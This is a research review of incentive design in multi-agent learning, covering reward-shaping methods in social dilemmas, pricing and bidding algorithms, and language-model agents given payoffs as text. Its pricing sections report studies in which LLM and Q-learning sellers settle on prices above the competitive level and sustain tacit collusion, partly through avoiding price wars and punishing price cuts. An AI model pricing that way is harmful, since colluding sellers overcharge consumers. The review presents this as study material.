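### Fixed incentives and a changing main reward

A coefficient that works at first can stop working if the main reward changes, for instance because a sensor degrades or demand for a product rises. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in methods that let agents reward or penalize one another.

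In one such method, called MATE, agents exchange tokens worth a fixed amount *x*. The researchers use a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. The tokens add 2*x* to each agent's reward when both cooperate. When only one cooperates, it gains *x* and the defector loses *x*.

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting, whatever the other agent does, if *x* is 1 or more. The usual value in MATE is exactly 1, the lowest value that meets this condition, so both actions give −2 against a defector. The next table shows the effect of multiplying all the original payoffs by the same number while leaving the token at 1.

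| Payoffs multiplied by | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| less than 1 | cooperate | cooperate | both cooperate |
| between 1 and 3 | cooperate | defect | both cooperate, or both defect |
| more than 3 | defect | defect | both defect |

Raising the payoffs by 1% makes mutual defection an equilibrium again. Without tokens, the same change would not affect the equilibria, because multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number does not change which action is best.

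When the multiplier *c* is between 1 and 3, the game is a stag hunt. In a large population, cooperating pays more if the share of cooperators is above (*c* − 1)/2. This threshold is only 5% when *c* is 1.1, so almost every population would still learn to cooperate. It rises to 50% when *c* is 2 and 95% when *c* is 2.9. A small change in the main reward is therefore enough to create a bad equilibrium, but most populations reach it only if the change is large.

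Many learning algorithms normalize an agent's total reward by shifting and scaling it to a standard average and spread. In a short version of the paper, Altmann and colleagues explain that this does not correct tokens that are too small or too large compared with the main reward, because normalization scales both by the same factor.

The researchers' own method, DRIVE, replaces fixed tokens with differences between the agents' rewards. An agent whose reward is at least as good as it expected reports that reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference, which then changes both agents' rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, this swaps the payoffs when only one agent defects. The defector gets −3 and the cooperator gets 0, so cooperating is always better. The transfer moves 3 from one agent to the other, which is the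 whole payoff range, so it isn't a small term, and it doubles if the main rewards double.

Altmann and colleagues trained agents 20 times with each method in several games:

- a prisoner's dilemma with 150 rounds
- a game for two or four agents, in which taking a coin earns 1 but costs another agent 2 if the coin is that agent's colour
- a game in which 12 agents collect apples that grow back only if there are other apples nearby.

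During training, the researchers multiplied the rewards by a number that rose steadily from 1 to 5, fell from 1 to about 0.02, or climbed in steps from 10. In a fourth condition, the rewards fluctuated. MATE had matched or nearly matched DRIVE in the coin and apple games when rewards were constant. With changing rewards, MATE agents cooperated substantially less in every case except the apple game with steadily rising rewards, and in some cases they cooperated less than agents with no incentives. DRIVE agents kept cooperating, apart from brief dips when the fluctuating rewards came close to zero.

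MATE's failure when rewards fell is harder to explain, because according to the table, smaller payoffs should make a fixed token more effective at securing cooperation. The tokens may have outweighed the task rewards, so that agents learned to collect tokens instead of coins or apples. Altmann and colleagues note that fixed incentives can become too strong when the main reward shrinks.

DRIVE relies on agents reporting their rewards honestly. An agent that sends false reward differences could impose undeserved penalties on others. The proof that cooperation is dominant covers two agents that follow the rules, and it does not guarantee that learning will lead to mutual cooperation.

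### Caring about other agents' rewards

When an agent gives weight to another agent's reward, doubling all the rewards also doubles the part that comes from the other agent, which avoids the same scaling problem. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that such prosocial agents are more likely to hunt together in a stag hunt. They then tested in experiments whether making only one agent prosocial is enough.

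In the basic game, hunting together gave a reward of 2 and foraging gave 1. The researchers varied the loss from hunting alone. A prosocial agent gave equal weight to its own reward and its partner's. Pairs with one prosocial agent learned to hunt together almost as often as pairs with two, and both kinds of pair did better than selfish pairs.

Giving equal weight to a partner's reward is a large change. If hunting alone loses 2 points, a selfish agent should hunt only if it is at least 75% sure that its partner will too, while a prosocial agent needs to be only 37.5% sure. With the other payoffs in this game, equal weighting halves the required confidence whatever the penalty for hunting alone. The results therefore do not show what a weight of 0.01 or 0.05 would do.

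A single prosocial agent had much less influence in some larger groups. Peysakhovich and Lerer arranged five agents in a star, with one at the centre connected to each of the others. Making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. When all five were connected to one another, one prosocial agent had little effect.

In another five-player game, each player chose an effort from 0 to 5 and received a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. Over 100 runs, groups rarely coordinated well on high effort, even when all the players were prosocial and the multiple was high. A likely reason is that if everyone else makes no effort, a player that raises its own effort by 1 loses 1 and leaves the others' rewards unchanged, so giving more weight to those rewards does not encourage it to make the effort.

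What agents happen to discover early in training also matters. Peysakhovich and Lerer designed two games on a 5-by-5 grid with the structure of a stag hunt. In one, picking a young plant earns the picker 1, but waiting until the plant is mature earns both agents 2. Making one agent prosocial helped in this game, because agents that move at random often find mature plants and learn that waiting earns more. In the other game, a stag follows the nearest agent and injures any agent that meets it alone. Agents moving at random usually reach the stag at different times, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid it. Making one agent prosocial helped little, and results clearly improved only when both were prosocial.

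### Guilt, envy and punishment

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) added two penalties based on differences between an agent's rewards and those of others. One, which they compare to guilt, reduces an agent's reward when it has earned more than others, and the other, which they compare to envy, reduces it when the agent has earned less. Both penalties use a running total of each agent's rewards in which older rewards gradually count for less.

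Groups of five agents played two games in which each apple gave a reward of 1. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from a river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and an area that the agents strip bare never recovers. Agents in both games can fine one another. A fine lowers the reward of the agent that imposes it by 1 and the target's by 50.

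| Added penalty | Coefficient | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 0.05 | large improvement, if most agents have it | small improvement |
| Envy | 5 | no improvement | large improvement, even if only one agent has it |

Guilt worked in Cleanup because an agent can quickly reduce its guilt by clearing waste, which means giving up apples while the others get more. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned regularly. The method needed many guilty agents because selfish ones could exploit them by staying in the orchard.

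In Harvest, envy worked because envious agents fined others that took too many apples, which made restraint worthwhile. A single envious agent could do this for the whole group. But the fines used up a lot of reward, so the group's total reward improved less than the number of apples it collected did. In Cleanup, fining an agent that did no cleaning gave it no direct reason to start.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup or the envy penalty in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. They conclude that the penalties work by giving agents an immediate signal about actions whose harm comes much later. In Harvest, for example, an agent that takes the last apples in an area gains at once, while the group loses out gradually.

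With an envy coefficient of 5, an agent that is one apple behind each of the others loses 5 at every step until the gap closes. The guilt penalty is small at each step, but it also accumulates. Suppose an agent takes one apple, nobody else has any, and the running total shrinks by 5% per step. The agent loses 0.05 in the first step, 0.0475 in the next, and so on. These losses add up to 1, which cancels the apple's entire value.

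Hughes and colleagues chose both coefficients because they gave the best results of the values tried. Altmann and colleagues later used the same coefficients in their own games. In the coin games with changing rewards, agents with guilt and envy never did better than agents without added incentives, and they also failed to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. These games had no fines, so envious agents could not punish others as they had in Harvest. A coefficient that works well in one social dilemma may not be useful in another.

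### A taboo on a harmless berry

Penalties can help agents learn to enforce a rule as well as follow it. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained agents to collect 24 types of berries, each giving a reward of 4. One type is poisonous, and starting 100 steps after an agent eats it, each berry the agent eats gives a reward of only 1. The delay makes it very hard for the agent to work out which berry was responsible.

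The researchers compared three sets of rules. The first had no taboos. The second made eating the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that ate it changed colour in the other agents' view, and any agent that then punished it received a reward of 15, while the offender lost 35. The third added a taboo on a harmless berry, with the same rewards and penalties. If an agent punished another that had not broken a taboo, the punisher lost 20 and the target lost 35.

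A taboo against eating a poisonous berry made agents better off because they could learn to avoid the berry from immediate punishment instead of delayed poisoning. Adding a pointless taboo helped them learn to punish offenders and obey the rules faster and more reliably, and it improved results midway through training.

Köster and colleagues had expected such a benefit because a second taboo gives agents more chances to practise punishing. To punish an offender, an agent has to recognize the colour change, approach the offender and aim at it. If all 24 berry types are equally common, an agent that eats at random breaks a taboo with one berry in 24 when there is one taboo and one in 12 when there are two. Agents see the same colour change whichever taboo is broken, so what they learn from enforcing one also applies to the other.

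The penalty is not small, since an offender loses almost as much as it would gain from nine healthy berries. Each successful punishment lowers the group's total reward by 20. The improvement appears in the middle of training, so it is evidence that the extra penalty speeds up learning, not that it leads to a different equilibrium. The penalty could still produce very different agents if a designer stops training early.

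### Altering rewards to find other equilibria

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the added terms in advance. A designer who doesn't know which equilibria a game has can instead use reward randomization, which means training agents on many randomly altered versions of the rewards, then continuing to train them on the original rewards. Any behaviour that persists may be an equilibrium of the original game, possibly one that ordinary training missed.

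In a stag hunt, suppose an agent receives 4 for hunting with a partner, 0 for hunting alone and 3 for foraging. If half of a large population hunts at the start, the average payoff from hunting is 2, so ordinary training always leads to foraging. Suppose the designer instead draws the payoff for foraging at random between 0 and 4. In half of the draws it is below 2, and the whole population learns to hunt. Everyone keeps hunting when the designer restores the original payoff of 3, because hunting has the higher average payoff whenever more than 75% of the population hunts.

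The results with altered rewards show that joint hunting was already an equilibrium, but they don't show that a small added term would have led the agents there. In this example, the payoff for foraging has to fall by more than 1, a quarter of the payoff range, to move the population across the boundary. The change can be temporary, like the gifts that agents stop giving once they have learned to hunt together.

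### Cause, repetition and tuning

Experiments in simulated games can establish cause more directly than observations of deployed systems. Researchers can train the same agents in the same game with and without an added reward term, so a consistent difference across enough runs must come from that term. The conclusion applies to that game and learning algorithm. Most of these games use small grids and offer between two and a few dozen actions, and their designers know exactly what counts as cooperation.

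Weng and Lee used 30 runs per setting and Altmann and colleagues used 20, while the Pong results rest on 10 test games per setting. Having few runs is a particular problem when a group of agents can reach either of two very different outcomes, because a few lucky starts can be mistaken for an effect of the added reward.

A researcher who tries many coefficients and reports the best one shows only that some coefficient can change the outcome, not that a typical one would. Most of the added reward terms were also large, either on each occasion or once they had accumulated over an episode. Li and colleagues provide the clearest test of a very small change by comparing *r* = 0.532 with *r* = 0.534, which differ by less than half a percent. The test was informative because they had already located the threshold and could choose values on either side of it.

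## Pricing and bidding algorithms

Economists can calculate in advance which prices competing sellers should reach, so markets provide a clearer benchmark for learning agents than most simulated games do. Researchers let algorithms set prices over many periods and see where the prices settle. Most of these studies vary the learning algorithm, the available information or a written instruction rather than a reward term, so they provide limited evidence about auxiliary rewards.

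### The standard test

Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each period both set a price, and 100 units of demand divide between seller 1, seller 2 and buying nothing. In the most widely used version, seller 1 sells

*q*₁ = 100 × exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1].

The seller with the lower price sells more, but the other still makes some sales. Researchers compare the outcome with two benchmark prices. The competitive price, also called the Bertrand–Nash price, is what sellers charge in the Nash equilibrium of the game played once. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both sellers would charge.

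| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (competitive) | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 (monopoly) | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.66, seller 2 charges 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

Both sellers gain if both keep prices high, but each gains more by undercutting the other. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of a return to competitive prices can sustain the monopoly price if the sellers are patient enough (here, δ of about 0.39 or more). Many prices are therefore possible in the long run, and the question is which one a pair of algorithms reaches.

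### How Q-learning sellers keep prices up

In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let two Q-learning agents set prices, a design that later studies followed. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) reports that the agents typically captured about 70% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits, without communicating or being instructed to cooperate.

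Each agent kept separate estimates for each combination of prices in the previous period. It could therefore learn that a price cut earns more now but leads to a state in which both sellers charge low prices. Because Q-learning estimates include future rewards, the estimate for a price cut can fall below the estimate for holding the price.

High prices can also persist because the agents have never discovered that undercutting is profitable. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) reviews research that distinguishes this "spurious" collusion from collusion that agents sustain by punishing price cuts. The reviewed work includes a proof that, in certain repeated games, learners with no randomness in their choices always converge to collusive outcomes, while learners that keep exploring at random do not.

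In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested UCB, an algorithm that always picks the price with the most optimistic payoff estimate instead of exploring at random. In their main market the cheaper seller gets every customer, which should push prices down to cost. With two UCB sellers, prices instead ended up 93% of the way from cost to the highest allowed price.

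The outcome also depends on whether an agent updates its estimates for prices it did not charge. An asynchronous learner updates only its estimate for the price it chose. A synchronous learner works out what every other price would have earned and updates all of its estimates, so it learns in each period how much it could have gained by undercutting. Compte (2023) notes in *Q-learning with biased policy rules* that competitive outcomes are more likely with synchronous updates.

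### A built-in bias towards cooperation

Compte also studied agents that favour cooperation by adding a bias *b* to their estimate for cooperating when they compare the two actions. The bias does not change the rewards or the stored estimates.

In Compte's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 2.5, and the cooperator gets −0.5. The agents explore in 10% of periods, choosing either action with equal probability. Once both mostly defect, they tend to keep defecting, because an agent that tries cooperating alone gets −0.5, which makes defection seem even better. Exploration leads both to cooperate at the same time in only about one period in 400.

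The next table gives averages over 90 runs of 10,000 periods, all of which started with estimates that slightly favoured defection.

| Bias of agent 1 | Bias of agent 2 | Periods with joint cooperation | Average reward of agent 1 | Average reward of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.56 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 74% | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 19% | 0.50 | 1.89 |

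A bias of 0.04 works because the two estimates often stay close together after cooperation breaks down. Both agents then keep switching between actions, and a slight push towards cooperation makes them more likely to resume cooperating before they fall into mutual defection. A one-sided bias of 0.08 is too large because the unbiased agent learns that it can defect against a partner that keeps cooperating.

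In this game, designers who each want to maximize their own agent's reward would add some bias. If both can pick from 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, Compte finds two pure equilibria, in which both choose 0.04 or both choose 0.06. But when cooperating against a defector gives a reward of 0.5 instead of −0.5 and the runs last 100,000 periods, the only equilibrium is for neither designer to add a bias.

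By adding this small bias to the choice rule, a designer can get an effect that would require a reward bonus twenty times as large. Compte scales the estimates so that, with a discount factor of 0.95, one period's reward counts for 5% of an estimate. To shift the settled difference between the estimates by 0.04, a reward bonus for cooperating would therefore have to be about 0.8. A bonus that large exceeds the 0.5 that an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, so it would make mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

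Compte then applied the idea to a market with seven possible prices. When the two sellers were unbiased and did not remember past prices, both charged the competitive price 60% of the time. Each seller's designer again had an incentive to add a bias, this time towards higher prices, and prices in the resulting equilibria were mostly above the competitive level.

### Learners that cannot collude

Nisan and Zerah identify a broad class of algorithms, domination-avoiding learners, that provably end up near the competitive price. An action is empirically dominated if some other single action would have earned more in almost every past period. A domination-avoiding learner eventually almost never plays such actions.

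In the standard market, this requirement alone brings prices down step by step. Suppose neither seller charges more than the monopoly price of 1.92. Then a price of 1.66 earns more than any higher price, whatever the rival charges, so both sellers learn to stay at or below 1.66. Once they do, 1.55 earns more than any higher price. The limit then falls to 1.51, to 1.49, and on towards 1.47. A similar argument rules out prices that are too low. Nisan and Zerah prove that the share of periods in which both prices lie within two grid steps of the competitive price approaches 100%.

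The class includes several standard algorithms. An algorithm in the class stays in it even if it runs a separate copy of itself for each of finitely many remembered situations. Memory of past prices therefore does not explain why Q-learners can collude. Nisan and Zerah attribute the collusion to foresight, because a Q-learner may avoid a price cut that has always been immediately profitable if low rewards tend to follow.

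Low regret alone does not prevent collusion. Nisan and Zerah construct learners whose average regret against the best fixed price shrinks to zero, but whose prices can become arbitrarily high in a market where customers must buy from one of the sellers. A designer who checks only for low regret could miss this risk.

Each step of the elimination in the proof requires one price to earn strictly more than another. On a fixed grid of prices, a reward term too small to reverse any of these comparisons therefore leaves the long-run prediction unchanged for every domination-avoiding learner, wherever it starts. There is no such guarantee in the stag hunt, because neither of its actions is dominated.

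Pricing algorithms can take a very long time to reach their long-run prices. Bichler and colleagues tested every pairing of seven standard algorithms ten times in their winner-takes-all market. After 10 million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB had competitive prices. Pairs that learned only from their own profits took a median of about 600,000 periods to settle, or 68 years if sellers change prices hourly. Pairs that used the rival's price to work out what every possible price would have earned settled within 10,000 periods.

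Algorithms that take future rewards into account do not always collude either. PPO, one of the seven algorithms, adjusts its policy to raise total reward over time, but its prices moved to the competitive level in five of its seven pairings.

### Auctions

Bidders in an auction are similarly tempted to bid low. If they all do, the winner pays little, but each could win more often by bidding slightly higher. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

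Earlier experiments with Q-learning bidders found that low bids are a bigger problem in first-price auctions. Rawat tested whether this depends on the algorithm by varying many settings at once in simulations of up to 100,000 auctions per trial.

| Bidding algorithm | Extra revenue with more bidders, as a share of the average | Format with higher revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed values for the item | 11% | no clear difference |
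| Q-learning, values that depend partly on other bidders' information | 12% | second-price, slightly |
| LinUCB, which predicts payoffs from observable features | 29% | second-price |
| Pacing, which spreads a fixed budget over many auctions | 18% or 27%, depending on the version | first-price |

The number of bidders affected revenue more than learning rates, discount factors or exploration did, but for pacing algorithms the size of the budget mattered most. This ranking applies to the ranges that Rawat tested, and testing a wider range for any setting could move it up the ranking. The choice of ranges is less likely to explain the change in which auction format did better. A designer who chose a format based on experiments with Q-learners could lose revenue when the real bidders use pacing, which Rawat describes as the dominant method on major advertising platforms.

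Rawat measured revenue without examining why bids were low. Bidders that save a limited budget and bidders that punish one another for bidding high can produce the same revenue, but the two cases require different remedies.

### Two instruction texts for language models

A language model can set prices without training in the market, because it can follow a written instruction from the first period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 the role of each seller in the standard market. In every period, the model received its unit cost, a record of prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past periods, and the notes it had written in the previous period. It then wrote new notes and chose a price.

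Both sellers received one of two instruction texts. The texts shared an opening that made long-run profit the top priority, and both asked the model to explore different strategies. They differed in the last few lines:

- The first text repeated the goal of maximizing profit and told the model not to take actions that undermine profitability.
- The second text allowed "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data, mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, and told the model to settle on a strategy only once it was confident that no other earned more.

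Fish and colleagues ran 21 simulations with each text, each lasting 300 periods, and averaged the results over the last 50 periods. Both texts led to prices above the competitive price of 1.47. The second text led to an average price of 1.69 and a profit of about 28.6 per seller, a little over halfway from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit. The first led to substantially higher prices, in some runs above the monopoly price of 1.92, and to profits close to the monopoly level.

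Before giving the models any market data, Fish and colleagues asked them whether lower prices lead to more sales. The models answered yes in all 20 trials with each text, so the answer did not depend on the second text. The wording seems to have changed how much that fact affected their decisions.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using only the first text. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72, so a much newer model still set prices above the competitive level. Without runs using the second text, the results don't show whether prices would still differ between the two texts.

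Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran both texts 21 times with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and again found significantly higher prices with the first. But prices were lower overall, and only 29% of the runs with the second text ended above the competitive price, so the finding that both texts raise prices depends on the model.

A third text shows that the effect of wording is hard to predict. Fish and colleagues changed the second text to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Impatience makes high prices harder for rational sellers to sustain, but the average price over 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as before. Price wars came up more often in the model's notes.

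The auction experiment is a cleaner comparison because its two texts differ in only one clause. Bidders received either a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments or a reminder that higher bids are more likely to win. Two bidders with the same value for the item competed in repeated first-price auctions, where competitive bidding leaves them almost no profit. Over 12 runs per text, the average profit was 11.5% of the item's value with the first reminder and 0.6% with the second.

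### Implanting reasoning to test its effect

One possible explanation for the price gap appears in the models' notes, where sellers with the first text more often wrote about avoiding price wars. But a model's written reasoning need not reflect what determines its choice, so Fish and colleagues tested the link by changing the notes.

The researchers returned each of the 42 runs to early points in periods 2 to 13. They replaced one seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes, and let it choose a price again. Testing three such sentences on both sellers in each run produced 3,024 new prices, which were on average 0.039 higher than the originals. Four sentences about undercutting, tested in the same way, lowered prices by 0.038.

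Both tests erased the notes, which could have affected prices by itself, but the prices moved in opposite directions. This is good evidence that the content of the plans influences the price. The sentences moved the next price by only about 4% of the monopoly markup, and the test does not measure how much of the eventual gap between the texts comes from worries about price wars. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans mentioned a price war.

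Fish and colleagues also looked in the price data for signs that sellers punished a rival's price cuts. With the first text, a seller whose rival cut its price by 0.10 charged about 0.01 less in the next period, and part of that reduction carried over into later periods. The response was about a fifth as large with the second text.

Punishment of this average size would not deter a rational rival. The estimates imply that if one seller cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and kept it there, its competitor would eventually lower its own price to about 1.87. The first seller would then earn about 39 per period, up from 33.8. The sellers may respond more strongly to large cuts than to the small, routine changes that mostly determine the estimate. If they don't, each is avoiding a price war that its rival would not start.

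### Patience, information and the number of sellers

Identical sellers are more likely to reach high prices than sellers that differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) used models based on DeepSeek-R1 to test what happens when sellers differ. They set each seller's patience by telling it the time horizon over which to maximize profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
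|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model (14 instead of 32 billion parameters) | 21% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

A short-sighted seller has little reason to hold its price, and one that cannot track its rival's prices has trouble noticing and punishing a price cut. Unequal model size did not have this effect, because the larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed. But prices took longer to settle.

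Patience mattered here, although the request to prefer earlier profit changed nothing in Fish and colleagues' market. The instructions may explain the difference, because a stated horizon changes the goal, while a general preference for earlier profit doesn't specify how much more it should count. The two teams also used different models, which could explain the difference instead. Keppo and colleagues report that a separate model, GPT-5-mini, responds to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion.

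Bichler and colleagues examined more closely the information that sellers receive. Their initial seller was much like those of Fish and colleagues: it saw the full record of past prices and named one price in each period. In the standard market, pairs of these sellers charged about the monopoly price. Making them choose from a list of prices, or give a probability for each price, did not lower it. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full record with a summary, roughly halved the gap between the sellers' price and the competitive price. When all these changes were combined and the model could revise its choice only every 50 periods, the price ended 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price.

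The sellers' notes changed in the same direction. Sellers discussed the opponent in 96–99% of their notes when they had full records and could see rival prices, but in only 3–6% when they had summaries and prices were hidden. Each condition had five runs, and results varied widely within the conditions that restricted information.

Restricting information does not always lower prices. In one 300-period run in the winner-takes-all market, a seller with full information faced one that could not see its rival's price. The fully informed seller kept returning to a high price, and the other learned from its own sales that it could charge just below that price. The market price averaged 0.26, compared with competitive prices of about 0.13 or less and a maximum allowed price of 0.36. A single run shows only that this outcome is possible.

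### Automatically improved instructions

Instructions that raise prices can arise without anyone choosing them for that purpose. In Tian's *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), a language model repeatedly revised the instructions shared by two sellers, using records of their prices and profits. After three rounds, total profit had hardly changed, but prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level. The revised instructions told sellers to keep stable price differences and avoid ties, and they also worked in markets that were not used in the revisions.

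The experiment shows that automatic tuning can make coordination more stable even when total profit, the number a designer is most likely to watch, barely changes. It does not show a switch from competition to collusion, because the sellers already charged high prices before the revisions.

### A warning, a penalty and an extra seller

Garra tested three ways to bring prices down, running each seven times per text. The first was a sentence warning that a regulator monitored the market and might impose penalties. The second deducted an actual penalty from profits without telling the sellers the rule. The third added a seller that charged a random price between 1.43 and 1.52.

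| Intervention | Average price, first text | Average price, second text | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Extra seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.39 |

The warning lowered prices with the first text, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive level. The extra seller had the largest effect, partly because a third product takes customers from the other two and lowers the competitive price. The gap between the texts was no longer statistically significant under any intervention, but with only seven runs for each, this is weak evidence that the gap had disappeared.

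The penalty is the closest thing in these experiments to an auxiliary reward term. Its signal is a running total of past overcharges, with older ones gradually counting for less. Its coefficient starts at 0.02 and rises when average prices over the last 25 periods are more than a fifth of the way from competitive to monopoly levels, or when prices have just increased.

With the first text, the penalty averaged only 4.7% of profit at the end of the runs. That figure understates the incentive because sellers were charging lower prices by then. If both sellers had held the monopoly price, Garra's formula would have taken about 16 of the 33.8 that each earned, or nearly half. A designer who judged the term by the penalties agents paid would wrongly conclude that a very small term was enough.

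Even after the penalty, a steady price of about 1.65 would have left each seller with around 26.9, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price. Yet the sellers ended closer to the competitive price on average. They may not have found the more profitable price, or they may have searched for it less because profits fell after each increase.

### Why an instruction is not a reward term

A designer can halve or double a reward term's coefficient, and during training the term changes which behaviour the agent learns. An instruction has no such coefficient and does not change the payoffs. The language models' parameters also stayed fixed throughout these experiments. The sellers saw even Garra's penalty only as lower profits in the record they read before choosing a price.

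The comparison between the instruction texts supports the idea that two markets with identical payoffs can settle at very different prices because of a design choice that seems minor. A designer therefore has reason to test several wordings of the instructions, just as a designer of rewards should test several coefficients.

A reward coefficient of 0.01 would not necessarily have an effect similar to that of a few lines of text. The text is short, but nobody has measured how strongly it pushes a model towards a price, so the incentive it creates may not be small. Fish and colleagues' two pricing texts also differ in several ways at once, including their advice on risk, undercutting and when to stop exploring, so there is no single quantity to vary to find a threshold at which behaviour switches.

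The high prices may not be equilibria either. Bichler and colleagues use the term "price regime" because nobody has ruled out that a seller could do better by changing its strategy while the other seller keeps its own. In the standard market, the calculation from Fish and colleagues' estimates suggests that undercutting might well increase a seller's profit.

### Evidence from real markets

In the main field study, of German petrol stations, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that pricing algorithms raised margins only when all local competitors had adopted them, according to Keppo and colleagues. This resembles the simulations, in which a seller that responds differently from its rival often brings prices down.

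The petrol-station study does not isolate the effect of any reward term. A station that adopts pricing software changes several things at once, including its pricing objective, its data on competitors and how fast it reacts, any of which could raise margins. The same limit applies to a 2026 study by Adams, Fang and colleagues, which Fish and colleagues cite for the finding that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. To attribute a price increase to one reward term, a researcher would have to compare sellers whose systems differ only in that term.

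## Language-model agents that receive incentives as text

Researchers have placed language models in prisoner's dilemmas, public goods games and shared fisheries, with prompts that describe the payoffs, fines and norms. The models' weights stay fixed, as in the pricing experiments, so an incentive can change behaviour only through how a model interprets the text.

### How a prompt differs from training

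If cooperating and defecting otherwise earn the same reward, even a 0.01 bonus for cooperating can set the direction of the updates during training, and thousands of these small updates add up.

When a bonus appears in a prompt, the model gives each action a probability based on the whole text, so the bonus does not accumulate through repeated learning updates. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 may leave those probabilities unchanged, shift them sharply or move them away from the rewarded action. A model that calculates which action has the higher payoff could let a bonus of 0.01 break a tie from the first round. Another might treat 0.01 as negligible, or respond mainly to the story around the payoffs. A model can adapt during a session if its prompt includes a record of earlier rounds, but it loses that adaptation when the record is removed.

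Deviation gaps and switching thresholds therefore describe what a model would do if it maximized the stated payoffs. Researchers can test whether the model maximizes them by making changes whose effect on a payoff maximizer is known in advance.

### Changes that should not matter

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether rescaling all payoffs, which leaves the best actions the same, changes how five commercial models play. The models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators each lost 2, two defectors each lost 6, and a lone defector lost nothing while its partner lost 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and ran 10,000 games in five languages.

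Cooperation changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models. The scale also changed how models responded to a one-line persona. At the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more when called cooperative. The effect of scale also depended on the prompt's language. Part of that difference may come from the translations, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties while asking models to maximize a reward.

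Smaller payoffs make trained agents with an entropy bonus act more randomly, but the language models did not all respond to payoff size in the same direction. A designer therefore cannot assume that a bonus of 0.1 in a game with payoffs up to 4 will work like a bonus of 10 in a game with payoffs up to 400. Han and colleagues did not test how the models respond to a bonus added to a single action.

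*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models in five games. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. But changes like this, which present the same information differently, had a detectable effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to the content or the set-up, such as a moral framing or a shorter memory, had one in 56 of 111.

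### Changes that should matter

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) varied the stakes in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and chooses ten times whether to pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 units, players keep what they have left. Otherwise, they lose everything with probability *p*.

An equal share of the target is 20 units. If all six players contribute it, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each expects 40(1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk. Nobody contributing is an equilibrium at any risk below 100%. Equal sharing is an equilibrium only if *p* is at least 0.5, because a player that contributes nothing while the others pay their share expects 40(1 − *p*) instead of 20. The deviation gap, the amount that player expects to lose by deviating, is 40*p* − 20, which is 4 at a risk of 60% and 16 at a risk of 90%.

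Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive risk, and their average contributions differed by at most 0.2 units between risks below and above 50%. The fifth, Grok 4.20, usually contributed far more than its share. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed at zero risk, where contributing only loses money.

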